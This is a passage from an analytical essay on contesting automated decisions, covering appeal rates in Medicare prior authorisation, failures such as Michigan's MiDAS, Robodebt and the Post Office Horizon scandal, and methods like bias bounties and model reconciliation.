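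Finally, suppose Nadia's file is accurate and she would be refused under every model, but she has just signed a contract for a much better-paid job, which the application form had no place for. The refusal was correct on the facts the lender had, but may be wrong once the contract is considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more information never makes an ideal predictor less accurate on average. A real lender has a harder task, because it has no model for how much the contract should raise her estimated chance of repaying, and applicants will mostly send in facts that help them. Nadia has to persuade a person, and they may end up negotiating.

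None of this proves that Nadia will repay. Someone whose finances look hopeless may win the lottery next month and repay in full, but no evidence available today could show that refusing them a loan was a mistake. A person contesting a prediction can usually show only that the institution misjudged the evidence or had too little of it.

### Letting people rerun the decision

Nadia could show that the false entry mattered only because the lender ran the software again. Stewart wants to let people run such tests themselves. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test copy of the version used in her case. She could submit up to 50 altered applications and see the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings. If the organisation had not kept the old version, the presumption would be in her favour.

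He gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who needs a score of 0.60 from a hiring program and gets 0.42. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 would raise her score from 0.42 to 0.71, and replacing some older programming tools on her CV with newer ones would raise it to 0.69. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon would raise it to 0.58, which is still too low. If a change turns a rejection into an acceptance, she would be entitled to appeal. She would not win automatically, but the employer would have to justify the difference.

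The employer might be able to justify considering the programming tools, since it may need people who know the newer ones, but the graduation year would be much harder to defend. Stewart accepts that someone has to judge which changes should make no difference, and that this will often be what the dispute is about.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited number of inputs, but their analysis suggests that reruns prove different things for Nadia and Maria. Nadia corrected a false fact, so her rerun shows what result the lender's model gives for her real circumstances. Maria entered a younger age than her own, so by their reasoning the mistake could be either her rejection or the acceptance of her imaginary younger self. If she is complaining of age discrimination, though, she may not need to know which, because she objects to the difference in treatment itself.

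People might use reruns to learn how to cheat. Stewart thinks 50 attempts are enough to find out whether a particular fact matters but far too few to map a complicated model. For fraud detection, where cheating is a greater danger, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, so he wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

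He expects the cost to be modest. Americans dispute their credit records about 8 million times a year, roughly once for every 25 consumers with active credit. Each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle, for a total of $40 million to $80 million a year. Disputes about hiring or medical decisions could well cost more, because someone has to decide what the test results mean.

Many people would also not know what to test. Stewart proposes a standard set of tests that runs on request, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for complicated cases. He compares this to American housing, where trained testers have posed as applicants since 1968 to detect discrimination. Even with this help, if the software has no place for Nadia's new job, rerunning it cannot show her whether the job should have changed the answer.

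### Health insurance: many refusals, few appeals

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the decision-maker and the person affected want the same thing, since a lender profits from finding people who will repay. They leave open what happens when interests conflict, as can happen in health insurance, where an insurer saves money in the short run by refusing to pay for care.

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for older people and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members get their cover from private insurers through a scheme called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the published figures do not separate decisions that involved software from those that didn't. The figures are therefore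 evidence of how people use appeals, but are of little use for judging how accurate the software is.

The insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF. They refused 4.1 million requests (7.7 percent) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the refusals (about 470,000), and the insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those (about 380,000) in whole or in part. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

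KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed. KFF calculated these figures differently from the 2024 figures and left out smaller insurers, so the change between the two years does not establish a trend.

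Medicare Advantage patients have more recourse than many people who face automated decisions. They can appeal a refusal, and if the insurer upholds it, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Yet most refusals go unchallenged. Some of them are surely correct, but KFF also describes the appeals process as complicated and time-consuming, and people who need prior authorisation are often ill.

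### How to read a reversal rate

It is tempting to infer that if insurers reverse 81 percent of the refusals people appeal, about 81 percent of all their refusals are wrong. That would follow only if the people who appeal were typical of everyone whose request the insurer refused. Consider two imaginary insurers whose reviewers always reach the right answer:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
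| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 92 | 92 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 23 | 23 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appeals | 8 | 708 |

Both insurers receive 115 appeals and reverse 92 refusals. At insurer A, nearly everyone with a good case appeals, and only 10 percent of refusals are wrong. At insurer B, people with good cases appeal no more often than anyone else, and 80 percent of refusals are wrong. Someone who knows only the number of refusals, the number of appeals and the reversal rate cannot tell the two insurers apart.

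The same method gives limits for the real figures. The insurers reversed about 9 percent of all their refusals in 2024. If the reviewers were always right, the share of refusals that were at least partly wrong was about 9 percent if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, and about 98 percent if they were all wrong. The published data fit any figure in between. To narrow the range, independent doctors would have to examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

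Reviewers can also be wrong, and a reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal, so the refusal could have been correct based on the original file. An insurer may also agree to pay for a treatment it still thinks is unnecessary, because its public quality rating suffers if the independent reviewer overrules it. That would raise the reversal rate without any change in the quality of the original decisions.

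KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by government inspectors on care after a hospital stay. Success on appeal varied greatly by type of facility. Insurers refused 12 percent of requests for stays in skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed against 18 percent of these refusals and won 95 percent of the time. For long-term care hospitals, insurers refused 65 percent of requests, and patients won 36 percent of their appeals.

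The nursing figures are good grounds for suspicion, and KFF asks whether insurers routinely refuse this care when they should not. But of every 100 refusals, insurers reversed about 17 on appeal and upheld one. Nobody challenged the other 82, so the figures do not show whether those refusals were justified.

In 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer relied on the program to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the program has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. Even if that share is correct, it covers only people who appealed, so it cannot establish how often the program is wrong about everyone else.

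UnitedHealth says the program helps to plan care and does not decide what the insurer will cover. Stewart lists the case, Lokken v. UnitedHealth, and a similar one against Humana as unresolved in December 2024. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed claims for breach of contract to continue. He ruled on which claims the law permitted, not on whether the allegations were true.

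### WISeR: paying companies to find savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has required prior authorisation for only a few services. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, extended it to 13 more services in six states under a trial called WISeR. Private companies use AI to help review the requests. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that officials expect prior authorisation to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

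The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group critical of the programme, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. About a month before the launch, a company called Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to its launch date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Two other companies turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

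Those numbers do not show that the refusals were wrong. CMS picked services that it considered vulnerable to fraud or waste, so it might have wanted a high refusal rate. Its rules also require a human clinician to review every refusal. The records contain little information about how the AI works or how often clinicians disagree with it.

How the companies are paid is a better reason for concern. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that government auditors found CMS calculates their pay from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. A company loses its payment for a refusal if the patient wins an appeal, and this would strongly deter wrongful refusals if people with good cases usually appealed. But in 2022, traditional Medicare refused 72,029 requests under its older rules and reversed only 1,323 of them at the first level of appeal. If WISeR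 follows the same pattern, a company will lose its payment on fewer than 2 refusals in 100. EFF reports that poor quality scores reduce its pay by only another 5 to 10 percent.

Without waiting for appeals, CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned, as Hanson describes. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages, which include CMS's requests to the companies for information. This supervision of the whole system, which Huq recommends, identified problems within weeks of the launch.

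Patients still had to wait. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours but often took longer, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. Delay is not one of Stewart's five points of failure, but it can prevent a challenge, because a patient cannot appeal a refusal until the company issues one.

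## What do past failures show about accuracy and the lack of appeal?

A patient under WISeR may wait weeks for a refusal, but she can appeal it. Michigan, by contrast, used software that quickly produced fraud accusations against unemployed people, and many of them found out only after the deadline for appealing had passed.

### Michigan: fraud by default

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, started work in October 2013. It cost $47 million, and a state report described it as designed to run "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). It looked for discrepancies between the wages that employers reported and the benefits that people claimed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes what happened when it found one:

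1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
2. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had deliberately deceived the state. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
3. It sent her notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Two of the notices had the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought she had acted on purpose.
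4. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

The software could not determine whether anyone had intended to deceive. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, never answered a questionnaire posted to her online account, and the agency billed her for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread, which made her partly to blame for missing the accusation but was not evidence of fraud.

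The state later reviewed every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, and nobody had appealed the other 62,784. Of those, the computer had decided 40,195 alone, and the agency reversed 85 percent of these fraud findings. Investigators had handled the other 22,589, and it reversed 44 percent of them. Altogether, about 70 percent of the findings that nobody had appealed were wrong. (The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

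In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS therefore often identified a real debt but wrongly labeled it fraud. The 44 percent figure is also evidence against the view that having a human in the process is enough. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same rules as the software.

Appealing on time did not always help. Grant Bauserman, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), had promptly protested a bill for $19,910. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund before dealing with his protest. Three months later the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and eventually returned his money. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. FOX 17 reports that judges upheld the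 state in only 8 percent of the fraud cases, although the other 92 percent included cases they dismissed or sent back as well as those they reversed.

The agency's director from 2014 later testified that, apart from a few hiccups, MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in a later opinion in the Cahoo case that an agency lawyer had advised against the fraud rules. The director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

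Compensation took much longer. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that the lawsuit lasted eight years. Not every claimant won. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two of the agency's supervisors, partly because the state had offered the remaining plaintiffs several procedural protections before it took away any benefits.

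### Robodebt: hundreds of successful appeals

Australians accused of owing money under Robodebt could appeal to a tribunal, which often agreed with them. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average calculated from tax records. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. If her employer reports the whole year as one period, the tax records show $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. The scheme would then count $500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported none. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, her calculated debt is $2,600.

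Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department also added a "recovery fee" of 10 percent. Before Robodebt, its officers had examined the most suspicious files by hand and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the student had to disprove the computer's figure. The department's lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

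Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2020. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, a total that may include people who never paid.

Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, had publicly defended the scheme's accuracy, saying that 99.2 percent of cases produced an accurate debt. The New Daily reported that the commissioner challenged him over this claim at the Royal Commission, an official inquiry. Her final report found that he had cited statistics "which he knew could not be right", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

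Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Carney, who sat on the tribunal, counts 220 rulings that invalidated Robodebt, a narrower category (Carney, 2023). In March 2017, he ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging his decision, but the department did not mention it to the tribunal in later cases.

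The department could ignore these defeats because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. If the department had appealed, the next hearing would usually have led to a published ruling. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against appealing one decision included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it. People who won could get their own debts set aside, but others kept receiving the same demands under the scheme.

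A Federal Court case brought by a woman named Amato finally stopped the Robodebt scheme in November 2019. Carney writes that the government had already cancelled her debt, and that the case went ahead only because the government would not pay interest on the money it had collected. The government settled a class action in 2020. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commissioner found that the ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) was still reporting on six people from the affair more than six years after the Amato case.

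Kyrou thinks that if later reforms had been in force, the tribunal would have begun to act against Robodebt by March 2017. The reforms require the tribunal to publish decisions with significant implications for policy and to report patterns of error to ministers. These requirements are a plausible remedy for Robodebt, but they would have helped less in Michigan, where so few people reached a hearing.

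### Arkansas: a system that officials could not explain

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped relying on nurses' judgment to decide how much help disabled people needed at home and began using an algorithm that worked from a questionnaire. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a spokesman defended the new assessments as more objective.

Calo and Citron (2020) write in *The Automated Administrative State* that severely disabled people in Arkansas were left alone for hours without food, medicine or a way to get to the toilet. They also say the system harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients. They presumably mean recipients in the home-care programme, since Medicaid also pays for ordinary health care for hundreds of thousands of others in the state.

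Recipients had little information they could use to contest cuts to their care. Lecher described how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the assessor could not tell her why. When recipients sued, department officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. The people who had designed and sold it could not, or would not, explain it. Under cross-examination, the department and its partners conceded that they had missed errors that the recipients had found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. Lecher reported that one of these errors concerned cerebral palsy and affected hundreds of people.

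Calo and Citron argue that this undermines the usual reason for giving agencies power. Legislatures delegate decisions to them because agencies are supposed to have expertise and to adapt to circumstances. An agency that cannot explain its own system has given up that expertise, and it cannot adapt if it has to accept the system's answer. A department may be able to use a tool without understanding it, as most people use calculators, but somebody has to be able to check the tool, and the Arkansas department had no one who could.

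The courts ruled against the system because of how the department explained and introduced it, not because it was inaccurate. In 2016 a federal court objected that the department's letters did not properly explain why it was cutting people's care. In 2018 a state court blocked the algorithm because the department had not given the public proper notice of the rule that introduced it. Both objections would have applied even to an algorithm that made no mistakes, and the department could have met them with better letters and a proper consultation while keeping the algorithm. Still, the lawsuits helped expose the errors by forcing officials to answer questions under oath.

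### When the courts believed the institution

Dutch parents and British postmasters could take their cases to proper courts, but for years most of them lost.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, began using a risk model trained on past cases to decide which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff had to review high-risk applications without knowing why the model had picked them. If they found a mistake, even a missing signature, the authority could demand back all the benefit a family had received for the year, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of parents harmed at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme later recognised more than 40,000.

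The authority defended itself by insisting that the law required full repayment, not by citing the model's accuracy, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed with its reading of the law. The parliamentary inquiry, which published its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, heard that officials assumed as a rule of thumb that about 80 percent of the parents in a suspected group were cheating, but stopped benefits for the whole group. Even if that estimate had been right, one in five of these families would have lost its benefit wrongly. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages almost entirely blacked out.

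The lawyer Eva González Pérez pressed the parents' case for years. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament then uncovered how widespread the practice was. The government resigned in January 2021.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting program, in British branches in 1999. Its bugs could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters, who ran the branches as self-employed contractors, responsible for the apparent shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use Horizon as an example of the harm that ordinary buggy software can do.

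The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust". When subpostmasters sued the Post Office, its expert witness used statistics to argue that bugs were very unlikely to explain their losses. The judge rejected his analysis. Even if bugs were very rare, they could still have caused a large share of the reported shortfalls, because real shortfalls may have been rare too. If a bug puts a false shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly accounts, and theft and carelessness together cause a real one just as often, half of the people who have to explain a shortfall are victims of the bug.

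A defendant in a criminal trial has a lawyer, a judge and often a jury, but they could do little for the subpostmasters without evidence about the software. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having problems. For years the Post Office also falsely denied that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

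Computer Weekly reported on the problem in 2009, but it took a lawsuit by more than 550 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, to get the Horizon software properly examined in court. In December 2019 the High Court found that its bugs could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in 2024, about 25 years after the first branches got the software.

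### What the failures can show

These failures do not prove that an accurate system would be illegitimate without appeals. MiDAS and Robodebt were very inaccurate at their intended tasks, so someone who thinks accuracy is enough can condemn both. Huq's right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would presumably have ruled out software that accused people of deliberate fraud but could not judge intent.

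Most of these systems were also unlike the technology that defenders of automation now have in mind. The district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Robodebt relied on division, Horizon was accounting software, and Arkansas used a fixed scoring method. The Dutch risk model learned from data, but it was used only to select whom to check. Officials demanded full repayment because of how they and the courts read the law.

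The five cases are also famous because they went badly. A benefits system that works does not prompt a royal commission, so these cases cannot show how often automated systems fail, or whether those with weak appeals fail more often.

Past failures are better evidence about how institutions come to believe in their systems. An agency that hears few complaints can easily conclude that it makes few mistakes. In Michigan, nobody had appealed 62,784 of the 67,739 fraud findings. If the agency had counted all of those as correct, it could have reported 92.7 percent accuracy even if it had lost every appeal. When it checked them, only about 30 percent held up. Unclear notices and short deadlines had kept people from objecting, so the agency did not learn how often it was wrong.

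The argument that accuracy can take the place of appeals depends on an accuracy figure that people can trust, and past failures in Australia and Britain show why that is a problem. In Australia, the minister was quoting an accuracy figure of 99.2 percent while tribunal members were rejecting the method used to calculate the debts. In Britain, the Post Office used the supposed reliability of its Horizon software to win convictions, and each conviction then made the software look more reliable.

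An institution can measure its accuracy reliably without individual appeals. In 2014, Michigan could have called the people named in a few hundred randomly chosen fraud findings. That would very likely have revealed the problem sooner than waiting for appeals did. Staff warnings, not a claimant's victory, led the director to switch off the automatic findings.

All five institutions also had some form of appeal. Robodebt's victims won hundreds of times, but the scheme continued, and British defendants had the full protection of a criminal trial. The existence of an appeals process therefore doesn't prove that wrong decisions get corrected, and neither does an accuracy score. In Michigan, people often lacked notice of the accusation, in Arkansas an explanation, and in Britain evidence about the software. Dutch parents could sometimes show exactly what had happened and still lose, because the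 courts thought the law left no room for leniency.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

A better test would be a carefully built machine-learning system with good results and no effective appeal. Amsterdam's Smart Check was carefully built but met neither of the other two conditions. Still, it avoided many of the faults that make the older cases easy to dismiss. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. In a joint investigation in 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened.

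The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. When they tested it on old cases, it was still biased against people with a migrant background, wrongly flagging them too often. After the developers gave some cases more weight in the training data, the bias shrank.

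In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. It also did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers. The city abandoned the project later that year.

Smart Check is good evidence that a fairness result from old cases may not hold for new ones, even when the developers are diligent and open. It also supports testing whole systems, because the city found the problem through its own measurements, without needing thousands of wronged applicants to complain first.

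But this case does not show whether accuracy makes appeals unnecessary. The model was not accurate enough to test this, it only suggested whom to investigate, and applicants could still challenge a refusal in the usual way. Some of the opposition also had little to do with error rates. A council representing welfare recipients in the city had opposed the project before the trial, partly because its members objected to being treated as suspects. A more accurate model would have sent investigators to fewer innocent people, but it would still have screened everyone who asked for help.

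## Do appeals make decisions more accurate?

Amsterdam ran a trial of its model, measured the results, and found that the model was biased. Appeals might reveal such problems continuously, because people the software has misjudged come forward with evidence. If so, even an institution that cares only about accuracy has a reason to want appeals.

An appeal can supply a fact the system lacked, such as Bismillah Bee's proof that the car belonged to another man. Many similar appeals can reveal a fault that affects thousands of files. Each decided appeal also gives the institution a checked answer, which it can use to retrain its model. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue in *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) that professionals who use predictive software, such as lawyers searching documents for a lawsuit, are less likely to accept a prediction passively if they can challenge it.

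Appeals do not always have these effects. Lyons, Velloso and Miller warn in *Designing for Contestation* (2021) that reviewing cases one at a time may miss a systemic fault such as discrimination, which an audit is more likely to find. For example, a woman rejected by hiring software cannot see that it also rejected most of the other women. Reviewers also make mistakes, and Huq warns that they can introduce more errors than they correct.

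### When review removes more errors than it adds

The fraud software in the earlier example flagged 19,800 honest claimants and 9,500 fraudsters, and missed another 500 fraudsters. It therefore made 20,300 errors in a million cases. Suppose 40 percent of the flagged honest people and 10 percent of the flagged fraudsters appeal, and reviewers decide 90 percent of each group's appeals correctly. Of the 7,920 honest people who appeal, reviewers clear 7,128. Of the 950 fraudsters who appeal, they wrongly clear 95. Appeals therefore reduce the total to 20,300 − 7,128 + 95 = 13,267 errors.

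The reviewers deserve little of the credit. If the agency had granted every appeal without reading it, the total would have been 13,330. Most of the useful information came from the choice to appeal, since 89 percent of those who appealed were honest. If the agency kept granting every appeal, though, fraudsters would soon learn to appeal too. Careful review is valuable partly because it discourages them from appealing.

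Now suppose a better system flags 1,000 people, 950 of them correctly. At the same filing rates, the agency receives 20 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones. Reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time correct 18 mistakes and make about 10 new ones. Reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time correct 16 and make 19 new ones, so the agency makes more mistakes with appeals than without them. Appeals reduce the number of mistakes only if reviewers are right more than 82.6 percent of the time, which is how often they would be right if they rejected all 115 appeals.

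In general, let J be the number of justified appeals, U the number of unjustified ones, and r the share of each that reviewers decide correctly. Let w be the number of wrongful releases that are as bad as one wrongful flag. Appeals reduce the total harm if

w × J × r > U × (1 − r), which is the same as r > U ÷ (wJ + U).

If a wrongful flag is five times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold in the second example falls from 82.6 percent to 95 ÷ 195, or about 49 percent. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would then do slightly more good than harm. Granting all 115 appeals would free 20 innocent people, which counts as much as preventing 100 wrongful releases, and would cause 95 wrongful releases.

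The formula supports one of Huq's points. If guilty and innocent people are equally likely to appeal, and both kinds of error count the same, appeals make decisions more accurate only if reviewers are right more often than the software's flags are. For the better system, reviewers would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time. As software improves, fewer reviewers will meet that standard.

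But an agency with 115 appeals can examine each one more carefully than an agency with 8,870. The formula also counts only the cases that reviewers decide, so it leaves out the 30 innocent people in the better system who never appeal. If the 18 successful appeals reveal a record-matching fault that also wrongly flagged 15 of those 30 people, repairing it nearly doubles the benefit.

### Complaints that improve the model

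Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, adapted the idea to prediction, so that a proven complaint about a group of people leads directly to a better model. It works like this:

1. Someone submits a description of a group that the model handles badly, such as self-employed loan applicants, and a replacement model that handles the group better. The replacement is necessary because some groups are simply hard to predict, and a high error rate does not prove that anyone could do better.
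2. The organiser tests both models on data set aside for the purpose. It multiplies the group's share of the population by the fall in its error rate, and accepts the complaint if the result is large enough.
3. The system then uses the replacement for people in that group and the old model for everyone else.

If self-employed people are 10 percent of applicants and their error rate falls from 30 to 20 percent, the overall rate falls by one percentage point, because nobody else's prediction changes. Groups can overlap, so a later repair might undo an earlier one. The full version of the method checks for this and, if it happens, returns members of the earlier group to a version of the model that worked better for them. Apart from small statistical errors, improving predictions for one group therefore doesn't make them less accurate for another, although the model grows more complicated with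 each repair.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students, who worked in 36 teams on American census data. One of the most successful teams made 15 repairs and cut the error rate from 28.0 to 16.7 percent. The first two repairs, a new model for men and another for women, had already cut it to 17.0 percent. Together they replaced the original model for everybody, so much of the gain may only show that the original was poor. The students could also see how rejected submissions had scored on the test data, which the full method would not allow, so some of the tiny later gains may be luck.

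The trial also produced some evidence that people improve automated searches. Teams that combined their own analysis with algorithms reduced errors more than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

None of this guarantees a correct decision for any one person. One of the team's repairs cut the error rate from 23 to 15 percent for people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. They were only 0.2 percent of the data, so the overall error rate fell by about 0.02 of a percentage point. Their complaint would have failed under a bounty that required an improvement of one full point. A complaint from a single wronged claimant in a test set of 100,000 would also fail, since correcting her case changes the error rate by a thousandth of a point.

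The method also relies on data the institution already has. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot repair bias caused by collecting the wrong data. It would not have corrected the false record about Bee's family either.

Institutions may not want the complaints either. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that a company running its own bias bounty has a conflict of interest, and that companies have little incentive to use what they learn.

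### Two models that disagree

A complaint can also take the form of a rival model. Suppose a consumer group thinks a lender underestimates some borrowers and builds its own model to prove it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that if both sides accept the same data, they can use their disagreement to improve at least one of the models. They take 10,000 borrowers whose outcomes are known and proceed as follows:

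1. They find the borrowers for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount, say five percentage points. They separate those whom the lender's model rates lower from those whom it rates higher.
2. They compare each set with what happened. Suppose the lender's model gave 1,000 of these borrowers an average repayment chance of 40 percent, the rival gave them 70 percent, and 65 percent repaid.
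3. The lender's model was 25 points too low and the rival 5 points too high. They correct the worse one by raising the lender's prediction for all 1,000 borrowers by 25 points.
4. They repeat this until the models agree about nearly everyone.

The two averages in step 2 must differ by more than five points, so at least one of them is wrong by more than two and a half points. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes. The reduction equals the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, here 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.00625. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

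Roth and colleagues conclude that nobody has to accept two equally accurate models that disagree widely, because developers can use the disagreement to build a better one. They say such disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, persists because developers usually restrict themselves to one type of model. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five widely used datasets, including COMPAS records and the German credit data. The paired models' predictions quickly became almost identical.

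This benefits borrowers as a group, but it could weaken an individual's appeal. Nadia, the loan applicant in the earlier example, could point out that 45 of 100 equally good models would approve her. If the lender reconciled those models and nearly all of them then refused her, she would lose that argument. The reconciled models would be more accurate on average but could still be wrong about her.

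As Roth and colleagues put it, the procedure guarantees agreement and not truth. If half of 1,000 borrowers with identical files will repay, two models could both give each borrower a 50 percent chance of repaying. The models would agree perfectly, but the lender could not use either one to identify which borrowers will repay.

Reconciling two models also leaves some disagreements. In an example from Roth and colleagues, the reconciled models still differ about 1 percent of people, or 10,000 in a population of a million. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction that favours the person, which is feasible because there are relatively few such cases. Even a procedure that settles disputes by calculation can therefore leave cases for human reviewers to decide.

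Roth and colleagues also describe a "contestable model" that people can challenge by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong. A consumer organisation could use such a system, but a single claimant with an error in their record could not, because challenges fail when the group is too small to measure reliably.

### How good are reviewers?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, often by letting people request human review afterwards. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight.

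Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that they follow bad advice and override good advice. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. He thinks ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes faulty systems look safe and shifts blame onto front-line staff. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they use the software.

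Some newer experiments support him. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people online to make predictions with the help of recommendations, which some of them could adjust. People were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its answers. But they were less likely to intervene when its answers were furthest from the truth, and the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate.

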